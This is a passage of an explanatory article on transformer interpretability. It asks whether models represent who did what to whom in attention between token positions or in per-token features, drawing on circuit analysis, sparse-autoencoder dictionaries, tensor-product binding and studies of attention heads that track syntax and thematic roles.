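# Attention between token positions as the place where transformers hold relations

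## What would it mean for a relation to sit in attention?

Sentences express relations between the things they name. "The tiger punched the panther" and "The panther was punched by the tiger" describe the same event, while "The panther punched the tiger" uses the same content words to describe a different one. A large language model has to distinguish the two events to answer a question about who hit whom. Where the model represents this difference is an open question in interpretability, the field that studies what neural networks compute internally. One proposed answer is that the difference lies in attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word of a text to another, and not in anything the model stores at a single word. This answer is called the routing claim for short.

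Linguists call the part a participant plays in an event its thematic role. The doer is the agent and the one affected is the patient. Predicate-argument structure links a predicate, usually a verb, to the participants that fill its roles. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the tiger and the panther to show that grammatical position alone does not settle the roles, because the subject of an active sentence is the agent while the subject of a passive one is the patient. A reader has to combine word order with the type of construction, though common sense is often enough, as in "the ball was kicked by the boy". Tigers and panthers are equally likely to punch each other, so only the structure of the sentence shows which is the agent. Reversible sentences like these are the fairest test of whether a model has worked out the roles.

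### Token positions and the residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If each word is one token, "The tiger punched the panther." has six token positions, with "tiger" at position 2, "panther" at position 5 and the full stop at position 6. The model keeps a separate vector, a long list of numbers, for each position. At first this vector reflects little more than which token is there. Each layer then adds another vector to it, and the running total at a position is called the residual stream.

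*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Layers read from it through a linear projection and write to it by addition, and what one layer writes stays available to later layers unless some layer removes it. At each token position, the stream is a vector that has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position after the last layer.

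A transformer layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The MLP applies the same nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately, so it can combine only information already at that position. Attention is the only component that carries information between positions. Elhage and colleagues start from a transformer with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one. Adding MLPs without attention would not change that. After "punched", such a model would predict the same continuations whether "tiger" or "panther" came before.

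Because of its architecture, a transformer has to use attention whenever it works out who punched whom. The routing claim has to be stronger than that, because information can travel through attention and then become an ordinary part of the vector at its destination.

### What an attention head computes

An attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and each add their output to the residual stream. GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. Elhage and colleagues divide a head's computation into two circuits. The QK circuit (for query and key) determines which positions the head attends to. The OV circuit (for output and value) determines what information the head copies from those positions and how it transforms that information.

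The QK circuit gives every pair of positions a score:

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the residual stream at the receiving position i, xⱼ is the residual stream at a possible source position j, and W_QK is a matrix that stays fixed after training. In practice, the model computes the score by multiplying xᵢ by one matrix to get a short query vector, multiplying xⱼ by another to get a short key vector, and taking the dot product of the two vectors. W_QK is those two matrices multiplied together.

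The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of the two vectors while the other stays fixed. If xᵢ is the sum of a and b, and xⱼ is the sum of c and d, then the score is the sum of four terms, one for each of the pairs a–c, a–d, b–c and b–d. Each part of a vector therefore affects the score only through its pairings with parts of the other vector. For example, a component at "panther" that means "noun after a verb" raises the score only to the extent that W_QK pairs it with something at the source position, such as a component that means "verb".

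A function called softmax then turns the scores for one receiving position into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. In an example with invented numbers, a head at "panther" gives a score of 3 to "punched", 1 to "tiger" and 0 to each of the other three positions it can draw on, including its own. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so "punched" gets about 78 per cent of the weight, "tiger" about 11 per cent and the rest about 4 per cent each. If the score of "tiger" also rose to 3, the weight on "punched" would fall to about 47 per cent, even though its own score had not changed, because the weights must still add up to 1. The full set of weights is the head's attention pattern.

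The OV circuit supplies the rest:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

The head multiplies the vector at each source position by the matrix W_OV, scales the result by that position's attention weight, and adds the sum over all source positions to the residual stream at position i. A head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, fewer than the residual stream has, so it can copy only some of what a source position holds.

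The choice of source and the content of the copy are therefore separate. Elhage and colleagues point out that once the attention weight is fixed, a source's contribution does not depend on anything else about the receiving position. Within one head, "tiger" contributes the same vector, apart from its weight, whether the tiger threw the punch or took it, provided the vector at "tiger" is the same. Any difference between the two cases must come from how much weight the head gives "tiger", which head does the copying, or what earlier layers wrote at "tiger".

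They also describe a thought experiment that shows the role of attention patterns. If we run a model made only of attention layers, record all its attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns held fixed, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens. The input determines the patterns, which set how information moves between positions, and the rest is weighted addition. Real models also have MLPs, which are not linear and hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so this is exact only for simplified models.

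The formulas leave out some details of real systems. Most models rescale the vectors before each layer reads them, and divide the score by a constant. Many also use rotary position embeddings to represent word order. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, note that these embeddings change the query and key transformations according to position, so a score can depend on positional information that appears nowhere in the residual stream. This matters more for a claim about relations, because word order helps determine whether the tiger or the panther threw the punch.

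### The causal mask

Most large language models generate text from left to right and use a causal mask, which lets a position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The sum in the output formula therefore runs only over j ≤ i. BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, has no such mask, so its heads attend in both directions.

Under a causal mask, later tokens cannot affect the vector at an earlier position. "The panther punched the tiger" and "The panther was punched by the tiger" begin with the same two tokens, so the vector at "panther" is identical in both sentences at every layer, although the panther is the agent in one and the patient in the other. The model therefore cannot mark the first noun's role at that noun. It can do so at "punched", where the presence or absence of "was" is already available, or at a later position. The complete relation, with both participants,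 can form no earlier than the second noun. For the same reason, Denning and colleagues use the vector at the closing full stop to represent a whole sentence in the left-to-right models they study.

### Features and interventions

Claims about what a vector holds usually rest on the idea of a feature, a direction in activation space that represents a property. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) write an idealised activation vector as x = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where each vᵢ is a feature direction and aᵢ is its strength. Most strengths are zero at any one time, and there may be more features than dimensions. This works because the directions are nearly orthogonal, so a feature's strength can be estimated from the dot product of x with its direction.

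A feature dictionary is a learned set of such directions. Researchers train an auxiliary network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild activation vectors from as few features as possible, then label each feature by the texts that activate it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used transcoders, which are sparse replacements for MLP layers, to train dictionaries of up to 30 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the order of a hundred features are active at a given position. Researchers dispute whether a list of active features can contain a relation, because adding a tiger vector and a panther vector gives the same sum in either order.

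Finding a feature does not establish that the model uses it, so researchers test this by intervening. In activation patching, they replace an internal activation with one from another input and see whether the output changes. A researcher might run a model on "The tiger punched the panther. The one who threw the punch was the" and save the vector at one position and layer, then run the model on the reversed sentence and put the saved vector in the same place. If the answer changes from "panther" to "tiger", it depended on something in that vector. The test does not identify what that something was, since a patch at the last position in a late layer, for example, may carry over only the finished answer.

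Attention knockout stops one position from attending to another. The researcher sets the score between the two positions to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero (the causal mask works the same way), and checks whether the model still answers correctly. A changed answer is evidence that the connection mattered, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the information may have arrived through a third position. Kamath and colleagues also suspect that when one head stops attending to a position, a head in a later layer begins to attend there instead.

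### Three versions of the routing claim

"Relations sit in attention" can mean several things, and evidence that refutes one reading can leave another untouched.

On the strong version, the relation exists only in how information flows between positions, and no vector at any position contains a direction for "agent of the punching". The small transformers of Elhage and colleagues show how that could be, because they use word order to compute queries and keys but do not write it into the residual stream. In such a model with one attention layer and one head, the head at the full stop adds up the same six source vectors for "The tiger punched the panther." and "The panther punched the tiger.", so its output can differ only if the attention weights differ. If the head favours nouns early in the sentence, the full stop receives mostly tiger in the first case and mostly panther in the second.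 Both outputs are blends of the two nouns, and nothing in them marks either noun as the agent.

An obvious objection is that attention patterns do not last. A head uses its pattern once, and later layers can read only what the head has written to the residual stream. A relation that existed only in the pattern could therefore affect an answer only through that output. A defender can reply that the output is the answer itself, "tiger", and that the model never needs a general representation of agents. The strong version therefore predicts that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, will find no direction for agents that carries over from tigers to lawyers. It also predicts that changing the attention pattern while leaving the source vectors alone will change the answer. Finding one such direction would refute the strong version for that relation if patching showed that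 the model relies on it.

In the middle version, the positions hold only codes that work like addresses or index numbers, and the relation is the match that attention computes between them. Wattenberg and Viégas describe two forms such a code could take. One is a pointer. The vector at "punched" contains the address "position 2" and nothing about tigers, and an attention head retrieves information about the tiger by matching the address to the position. The other is a shared identifier, as in a database, where two positions belong together if a certain projection of their vectors is nearly equal. The identifiers could be practically random from one text to the next, as long as different ones stay far apart. A feature dictionary might then find no stable direction to label, and an observer who isolated the code at one position would learn nothing about who punched whom without seeing its partner.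 In a model with a causal mask, the later position has to copy the code from the earlier one, because "tiger" cannot receive anything from a verb that follows it.

Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models, are a small and well-understood case of this kind. They handle the relation "came directly after". A head in the first layer copies to each position information about the token just before it. A head in the second layer compares the present token with those copies, attends to the position where they match, and raises the probability that the token there comes next. If "Mr Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and "Mr" appears again, the second head attends to "Dursley". Its attention pattern connects the right positions, but we can't tell why from the pattern alone, because the match depends on what the first head wrote.

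More recent work looks for the codes themselves. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, present methods for identifying low-dimensional features that a model writes into tokens and reads from them, and tie these features to the attention mechanism. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds that attention scores are high when query and key features line up within low-dimensional subspaces. Some of the subspaces it identifies in large models concern binding, which is how a model represents which items belong together. A natural test of the middle version is to swap the codes of two items and leave their other contents unchanged. If the model then attributes the punch to the panther, that would show the link was in the codes.

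The weak version accepts that the relation ends up as a direction at some position, where a good enough dictionary could find it. It claims only that the edges between positions are needed to show how the relation got there and which items it links. The mechanism could be what Wattenberg and Viégas call writing to slots. Suppose one head copies agents to the full stop through a matrix A₁ and another copies patients there through a different matrix A₂. The full stop then holds x + A₁·tiger + A₂·panther when the tiger is the agent, and x + A₁·panther + A₂·tiger when the panther is. These vectors differ, and a later layer that reads the A₁ slot recovers the agent. Attention layers do something close to this by construction, but Wattenberg and Viégas say the match is inexact because the matrices of real heads are low rank and their slots may overlap.

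Under the weak version, a direction for "tiger as agent" can still be read at the full stop, but it may not identify which tiger acted. In a text with two tigers, one that punches and one that watches, the direction can be the same whichever threw the punch, and tracing the information back to a position shows which one did. Attribution graphs, which draw the linear effects of features on one another for a single prompt, record this kind of link. The disagreement between the weak version and a pure feature view is therefore mostly about what an explanation has to include.

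A single model could also satisfy different versions at different layers. A head in a middle layer might find the agent by matching codes and write the result into a slot at the full stop, where later layers use it as an ordinary feature. Patching the noun positions in early layers would then support the middle version, while probing the full stop near the end would support the weak one. A result is therefore evidence for or against a version only at the layers and positions tested.

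## What can a list of features at each token miss?

Suppose a researcher runs a very good feature dictionary on "The tiger punched the panther." and gets the active features at each of the six token positions. On a pure feature view, a complete enough list of these features would contain everything the model has worked out about the sentence, including who threw the punch. This is true only if a sum of features can express a relation.

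### Why a sum of features has no order

In the simplest picture of a vector, which Wattenberg and Viégas call a "bag of features", the vector holds a set of properties, each present to some degree, with no further structure. Their example is a scene with a duck and a capybara. If the vector for the scene is the duck vector plus the capybara vector, it is the same whether the duck sits on the capybara or the capybara sits on the duck.

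If tiger is (1, 0, 0), punch is (0, 1, 0) and panther is (0, 0, 1), then "The tiger punched the panther" and "The panther punched the tiger" both add up to (1, 1, 1). No later layer can recover the agent from this vector alone, because it is the same for both sentences. Extra features for "has an agent" and "has a patient" would not help, since both sentences have one of each.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn raised this worry about connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind as a network of simple units. They argued that in a classical symbol system, the symbol "Mary" is literally a part of the symbol "John loves Mary", and the system's operations depend on how the parts fit together. In a network node labelled "A&B", only the label has parts, and the network would run the same way under any other label. A researcher who labels a direction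 in a feature dictionary "tiger as agent" can likewise mistake the label's structure for the direction's, even though the direction has no tiger part or agent part.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, but they denied that a set of connectionist features was itself a symbol system. Interpretability researchers face a narrower version of this problem. The transformer may well have some way to represent who punched whom, but the researcher's list of features leaves it out.

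### Binding a participant to its role

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, developed an answer that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. Fillers and roles are both vectors, and to bind a filler f to a role r one takes their tensor product f ⊗ r, which consists of every product of an entry of f with an entry of r. The whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

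s = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

For the tiger and the panther, let the role vectors be (1, 0, 0) for agent, (0, 1, 0) for predicate and (0, 0, 1) for patient. Each binding is then a 3 × 3 grid with a single 1 in it, and the sums are as follows.

| Filler | Tiger punches panther: agent | predicate | patient | Panther punches tiger: agent | predicate | patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
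| punch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| panther | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two grids differ, but adding up each row gives (1, 1, 1) for both. Summing removes the roles and leaves the bag of features again. To find the agent, we multiply the grid by the agent vector, which picks out the agent column, tiger in the first case and panther in the second.

Retrieval is this exact only because the role vectors are at right angles. Suppose there are two roles, with agent at (1, 0) and patient at (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying by the agent vector then returns tiger plus 0.6 times panther. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead removes the panther term, because that vector has a dot product of 1 with agent and 0 with patient. Smolensky showed more generally that a network can extract the parts with complete accuracy as long as the structure does not saturate the network's capacity.

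Binding a 4,000-dimensional filler to a 4,000-dimensional role with a tensor product produces 16 million numbers, while a token position in such a model holds only 4,000. Wattenberg and Viégas describe much of the later literature as ways to compress the product back into the original space. The slots from the previous section, where one matrix copies agents and another copies patients, are one such compression for a fixed set of roles. Wattenberg and Viégas see no obvious counterpart of the full tensor product in current deep learning architectures, and the evidence they review from real networks is mixed.

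Even with role vectors, a single sum can mix up two events. If all the bindings for "The tiger punched the panther and the lion punched the leopard" are added into one vector, it contains tiger and lion as agents and panther and leopard as patients. The vector would be the same if the tiger had punched the leopard and the lion the panther. Smolensky notes the underlying limit for the strings ax, bx, ay and by. No choice of vectors can make all four linearly independent, because ax + by and ay + bx contain the same bindings and are therefore always equal. A further role for each event would keep the two punches apart, and the tensor product allows this because it can be applied again to its own output.

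### Where the relation gets lost

A feature list can fail to show who punched whom for several reasons, and not all of them support the routing claim.

The crudest way to lose the relation is pooling, where the researcher merges the lists from all six positions into one list for the sentence. Tiger, punch and panther then appear on that list whichever animal threw the punch. This is the (1, 1, 1) case, but here the researcher has caused it, because the model kept six separate vectors. Keeping six separate lists solves the problem.

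The dictionary may also have no entries for roles. Suppose the full stop holds A₁·tiger + A₂·panther, where A₁ and A₂ are the matrices that write to the agent and patient slots. A dictionary with only plain tiger and panther directions cannot rebuild that vector, and the roles end up in its reconstruction error. But Wattenberg and Viégas argue that under ideal conditions, a capable dictionary given many vectors of the form x + Ay, built from m underlying features, should find each original feature vᵢ and a transformed copy Avᵢ, for 2m directions in all. They call the copies echo features. A researcher might then see two entries that respond to tigers and label both "tiger", leaving the role in the dictionary but missing from the labels. Finding a single matrix that maps many features onto their apparent duplicates would be strong evidence of echoes.

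The remaining loss occurs even with a good dictionary and a separate list for each position. The lists give no evidence that the model has parsed the sentence, or how. A researcher who sees tiger at position 2, punched at position 3 and panther at position 5 can work out the roles, but only by using their own knowledge of English. If the model relies on a match between a code at "punched" and a code at "tiger", the relation is a property of the pair, and a better description of either position alone won't capture it. Only this loss supports the routing claim, because the other two call for better bookkeeping and better dictionaries.

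### What the causal mask rules out

A better dictionary would not solve one part of the problem. In a left-to-right model, the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones, so any dictionary, whatever its size or training, will list the same features at "tiger" in "The tiger punched the panther." as in "The tiger was punched by the panther."

A feature for "probable agent" might still be active at "tiger", because English subjects are often agents. It would be just as active in the passive sentence, where the tiger is not the agent.

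The second noun, "panther", comes after the verb in both sentences, so the model can distinguish "punched the" from "punched by the" and record the panther's role at that token. A search for role features could therefore find them at second nouns but not at first nouns, simply because of the causal mask. In a model such as BERT, which has no causal mask, it could find them at both.

A left-to-right model also doesn't have to record the first noun's role at a later position until it needs that role to predict a word. If the text continues "The one who threw the punch was the", attention heads at the last position can use the form of the verb to choose between the earlier nouns and retrieve "tiger". In that case, a researcher who listed the sentence's features before this continuation would find none marking the agent, even if the model always answered correctly.

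### Can a later token carry "tiger as agent"?

Defenders of feature lists can reasonably reply that the vector at a later position reflects its context, so the features there need not be the meanings of single words. A feature at the full stop could be "tiger as agent", and researchers use linear probes to look for role information of this kind. The list at the full stop would still be a bag of features, but it would read "tiger as agent, punch, panther as patient" for one sentence and "panther as agent, punch, tiger as patient" for the other.

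Fodor and Pylyshyn considered nearly the same proposal, with features such as "+John-subject" and "+Mary-object". These features work for one event, but not for the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. The set then contains John and Bill as agents, Mary and Sally as patients, and both verbs, but it does not determine who hates whom. More specific features, such as "agent of a hating of Sally", would determine this, but the system would need about as many primitive features as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn add in a footnote that such a system still cannot distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary".

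The number of features needed depends on how specific they have to be. The figures below assume 10,000 nouns and 5,000 verbs, with two roles per verb.

| What each feature stands for | Example | Features needed |
|---|---|---|
| A noun in a role | tiger as agent | 20,000 |
| A noun in a role of one verb | tiger as agent of punching | 100 million |
| A whole event | tiger punches panther | 500 billion |

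Features for nouns in roles would fit easily into one of Ameisen and colleagues' 30-million-feature dictionaries. Nouns in verb-specific roles would need more than three such dictionaries, and whole events nearly 17,000. Most of these combinations never occur in text, which lowers the totals, but a dictionary may miss combinations that are rare, as a tiger punching a panther surely is. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough for a dictionary to find while "inspiring architecture" is too rare. They call representations that standard methods miss in this way dark matter.

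A transformer can avoid the problem that Fodor and Pylyshyn's feature set could not, because it keeps a separate vector for each token position. The vector at the end of "John loves Mary" can represent John as agent and Mary as patient, and the vector at the end of "Bill hates Sally" can represent the other pair. The simple features from the first row of the table are then enough. But the position now shows which agent goes with which patient, so part of the relation depends on attention: a later token that needs this information has to attend to the right position.

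It also assumes that the model stores the role somewhere. Wattenberg and Viégas cite growing evidence that networks represent features as directions, but the claim that many properties are directions is much weaker than the claim that everything the model can work out is a direction. A pocket calculator adds correctly without storing the rules of addition as an entry to look up. Several heads might likewise work together to treat agents correctly, with no direction for "agent" at any position. Researchers could also miss directions that do exist. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which stands for nothing in the program's input. Researchers who label features by the texts that activate them would have trouble recognising a model's equivalent of that counter, and similar trouble recognising a code that only marks which items belong together.

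### Do dictionaries learn composed features?

The reply from context works only if dictionaries contain entries like "tiger as agent". There is some reason to expect such entries, because the usual training objective favours combinations. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example in which red things are often triangles, so an autoencoder can reduce its number of active features by learning "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle". Combining features also lowers the penalty in autoencoders that are penalised by the sum of their feature strengths. Suppose red and triangle are unit vectors at right angles, each present with strength 1. Two separate features give a penalty of 2, while one unit vector halfway between them rebuilds the same activation with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41.

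*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a 2024 post, tested this on data whose true features were known. Each data point combined one of two features from one set with one of two from another, and all four pairs were equally common. A model with two hidden dimensions learned to reproduce the data, and the experimenters trained autoencoders on its activations. Across a wide range of learning rates and penalties, the autoencoders mostly learned the pairs instead of the four underlying features. This tendency weakened but did not disappear when 75 per cent of the data points contained only one feature.

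A two-by-two case is special because it has as many pairs as features. With n features in each set, there are n² pairs but only 2n features, so each pair becomes rare as n grows, and the post predicts that autoencoders will then find the true features. Thematic roles fall in between. With 10,000 nouns and two roles, a noun that is the agent half the time forms a noun-role pair half as common as the noun. By that reasoning, a dictionary could plausibly learn "tiger as agent" but not "tiger punches panther".

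Large dictionaries contain features for combinations of properties. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a language model that Bricken and colleagues analysed in 2023. Its dictionary had no single feature for English prepositions, but it had one for prepositions in scientific or statistical contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. These features combine a word class with a topic, but they don't represent a relation. If a model represents a picture of a red circle and a blue triangle by just adding up the four properties, a "red triangle" feature will be active even though the picture contains no red triangle. A dictionary can separate the tiger's punch from the panther's only if the model's vectors for the two differ.

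Combined features also make it harder to tell whether a model has a general notion of an agent. As a dictionary grows, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones, such as separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. In a related problem called absorption, the broad feature remains but has what *Tree SAE* (2026) calls "blind spots", cases where only a more specialised feature activates. An "agent" feature might thus fail to activate for tigers because "tiger as agent" is active instead. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the conditions for an optimal dictionary and concludes that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies. Finding a hundred features for particular agents and none for agents in general would therefore be little evidence about whether the model itself has the general one.

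Such features may be separable into simpler parts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation* reports a 2025 finding by Leask and colleagues that a single learned feature is often close to a sparse mixture of more basic "meta-latents". If "tiger as agent" and "lion as agent" shared an agent component, they would have the internal structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn found missing from "+John-subject".

### Do the effects of features add up?

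Listing features also implies that each one can be understood separately and then combined with the others. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee et al., 2025) tested that assumption on two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using about 383,000 training sentences generated from a grammar with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most of the autoencoder features responded to no more than one of these concepts, but each concept was spread over many features. Simple classifiers needed at least ten features per concept before their accuracy levelled off.

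The features looked less specific to single concepts when the experimenters intervened. They took the feature with the most influence on a concept, raised it to five times its maximum, and measured the change in that concept and in unrelated ones. On their selectivity score, 1 means that the target concept changed as much as all the unrelated concepts combined. The average was between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of the twelve reported combinations of model, autoencoder and training data. But when they steered two features at once, the joint effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with R² between 0.93 and 1.00.

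Active and passive voice was one of the four concepts, which brings the experiment close to thematic roles without testing them. A feature for "passive" does not identify who threw the punch. And the neat addition that Mueller and colleagues found for sentiment and subject area cannot hold for voice and noun order in a model that gets the roles right. Take the log-odds that such a model names the tiger as the one who threw the punch, with invented numbers:

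- "The tiger punched the panther": +3
- "The tiger was punched by the panther": −3
- "The panther punched the tiger": −3

Changing the voice lowers the score by 6, and so does swapping the nouns. Making both changes gives "The panther was punched by the tiger", where the tiger is the agent again, so the score has to return to about +3. If the two effects added up, it would be −9. Voice and noun order must therefore interact somewhere between the input and the answer.

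*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) describes a method that could help find where the model works out these roles. It keeps or removes subsets of selected features, holds the rest of the activation fixed, and measures the model's response to each subset. The paper starts from the point that features which add together in a dictionary may not have additive effects, because later computation can make them reinforce or suppress one another. If features for voice and for the nouns interact strongly at some layer, the model has probably not finished working out the roles there, whereas a role feature that already predicts the answer by itself suggests that the model probably has finished.

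One could also build the interactions into the dictionary. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, trained a 50,000-feature autoencoder on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then added a component that predicts what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, using weighted sums of features and products of feature pairs. The component cut the reconstruction error by 23.4 per cent, but the products accounted for only 4.5 per cent of that reduction, or about one percentage point. Claflin suggests that a much larger ordinary autoencoder could have learned some of the rest. The products contributed more when he trained both parts together. With 3 per cent of the parameters, they alone achieved 16.5 per cent of the total improvement in how well the reconstruction preserved the model's predictions.

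These results come from one model and one researcher, but they suggest that a plain sum misses something the model uses, though that may not be roles. The product of "tiger" and "panther" is the same in either order, so multiplying features separates the two punches only if one of the features already carries a role.

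## Do attention weights follow who did what to whom?

If a model uses attention to work out who punched whom, some of its heads should systematically link "punched" to the tiger or the panther. Researchers were already looking for heads like this in 2018, starting with grammatical relations, which are easier to check than thematic roles because linguists have annotated them in large collections of text.

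### Heads that follow grammatical dependencies

A dependency parse links each word of a sentence to a parent word and labels the link. In "The tiger punched the panther", "punched" is the parent of both nouns, with "tiger" as its subject and "panther" as its direct object. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) compared the 144 attention heads of BERT's base version with parses of Wall Street Journal articles. They treated each head as a classifier that needs no training. For each word, they took the other word it attended to most as the head's prediction, and counted how often the two words had a particular dependency relation.

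Word order makes many of these predictions easy. English determiners usually come just before their nouns, so a head that always attended to the next word would do well on determiners without tracking any grammar. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each relation. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 40.0 per cent for the rule. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4 per cent and the rule 70.2, so that head may just be attending to a word at a fixed distance.

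Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, ran a similar test on the part of a translation model that reads the English source. This part has no causal mask. They called a head syntactic only if it was at least 10 per cent more accurate than always choosing the most common relative position. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, tested the large version of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. They added a second baseline, a BERT with random weights, whose best head found only 12.9 per cent of the object links. The table gives the best head for each relation, with the positional baseline after the slash.

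| Study | Model | Subject–verb, % | Object–verb, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | BERT-base | 58.5 / 45.5 | 86.8 / 40.0 |
| Htut and colleagues | BERT-large | 60.7 / 40.4 | 86.4 / 40.5 |
| Voita and colleagues | English–Russian, WMT data | 52 / 35 | 78 / 41 |
| Voita and colleagues | English–Russian, film subtitles | 77 / 45 | 84 / 46 |

The heads were much more accurate on objects than on subjects, except in the model trained on subtitles. Voita and colleagues suspect that subtitles differ because they have more first- and second-person subjects, which a translator into Russian must track to choose the right verb form.

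No single head could parse a whole sentence. The best head in Clark and colleagues' study found the right parent for 34.5 per cent of words, compared with 26.3 per cent for a rule that always picks the next word to the right. Htut and colleagues used a more generous method. They gave each head the correct root and computed the tree that connects all the words with the greatest total attention. These trees were still not much better than a chain linking each word to its neighbour.

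The heads do much better in combination. Clark and colleagues trained a probe to predict each word's parent from a weighted sum of all the heads' attention weights, and it predicted 61 per cent of parents correctly. A version that also adjusted the weighting to the two words involved reached 77 per cent. The same probe reached only 30 per cent with attention from a BERT with mostly random weights, and a small network given the words and the distance between them, but no attention, reached 58 per cent. So BERT's attention patterns contain a good deal of syntax, spread over many heads.

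Voita and colleagues also tested whether the heads matter for translation. They continued training the model with a penalty that pushed it to switch heads off. With 38 of its 48 source-side heads off, the model scored 0.15 points lower on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Heads with clear positional or syntactic functions were the last to be switched off. This is evidence that translation depends on them, though the remaining heads could have adapted during the extra training.

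None of these tests measured thematic roles. In "The tiger was punched by the panther", "tiger" is still the grammatical subject, so a head that links subjects to verbs would connect "tiger" and "punched", just as it would in "The tiger punched the panther". Another BERT head links the "was" of a passive to its verb with 82.5 per cent accuracy. A model could combine the two links to identify the tiger as the one punched, but neither head's attention pattern shows this by itself.

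### Comparing whole sentences

Denning and colleagues, whose example used the tiger and the panther, tested thematic roles directly. They studied BERT, GPT-2 Small, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and Persimmon, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2023. All four were trained only to predict words, without human feedback.

Their first experiment began with 94 active sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author". They wrote four variants of each:

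- **same roles, same syntax:** "The attorney rescued the writer"
- **same roles, different syntax:** "The author was saved by the lawyer"
- **reversed roles, same syntax:** "The author saved the lawyer"
- **reversed roles, different syntax:** "The attorney was rescued by the writer"

The second and third variants matter most, because both keep the original nouns and verb. The original should be closer to the passive if the model's vectors mainly reflect meaning, and closer to the reversal if they mainly reflect syntax. Denning and colleagues measured closeness by the cosine of the angle between the vectors at the full stop or, in BERT, at a special opening token.

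In all four models, the reversed sentence was closer to the original than the passive was. The main text gives results for the last layer, but the pattern held across layers. It also held for most individual sentences, an estimated 95 to 100 per cent for BERT and 77 to 91 per cent for Llama 2. In contrast, when 120 people rated sentence pairs for similarity from 1 to 100, with no mention of roles, they rated the active–passive pairs as more similar than the reversed ones.

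The cosine also depended strongly on word choice. In all four models, "The lawyer saved the author" was closer to its reversal than to "The attorney rescued the writer", which means nearly the same thing. The passive contains "was" and "by", which the reversal lacks, and this may also account for some of the main result.

A cosine compares entire vectors, so it can miss a property that takes up only a small part of them. In an invented example, a vector has one coordinate for the words used, one for syntax and one for roles. The original sentence is (4, 3, 1), the passive is (4, −3, 1) and the reversal is (4, 3, −1). The original has a cosine of 0.92 with the reversal and only 0.31 with the passive, although the third coordinate alone identifies the roles perfectly.

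### Ten attention weights

The second experiment looked for such a coordinate. Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another, in 50 sets that each had two versions of 12 grammatical structures. "The man gave the milk to the woman" and "It was the milk that was given to the woman by the man" have the same roles, and each has a counterpart in which the woman is the giver. The recipient counts as the patient here. With so many structures, a classifier cannot rely on a simple trick, such as checking whether the nouns have changed places and "by" has appeared.

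For each layer of each model, they trained a linear classifier to decide whether two sentences had matching or opposite roles, using the difference between the two sentence vectors as input. They trained it on 9,000 pairs from 10 of the 12 structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 ways of leaving out two structures.

Many layers were reliably more accurate than the 0.5 expected from guessing, but mostly below 0.6. The best was layer 5 of GPT-2, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.594 to 0.667. Its accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which structures were left out, and in nearly 35 per cent of the splits it was no better than chance. If the classifier had found a general code for roles, its accuracy should not vary so much with the structure.

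Denning and colleagues then tested the attention heads on the same task. Each sentence has four content words, such as "man", "woman", "gave" and "milk", with 12 directed links between them. The team excluded the two links between the verb and the thing given, which left 10 attention weights per head. Depending on the sentence structure, some of these links run from an earlier word to a later one, which a causal mask blocks, so the team could run this test only on BERT.

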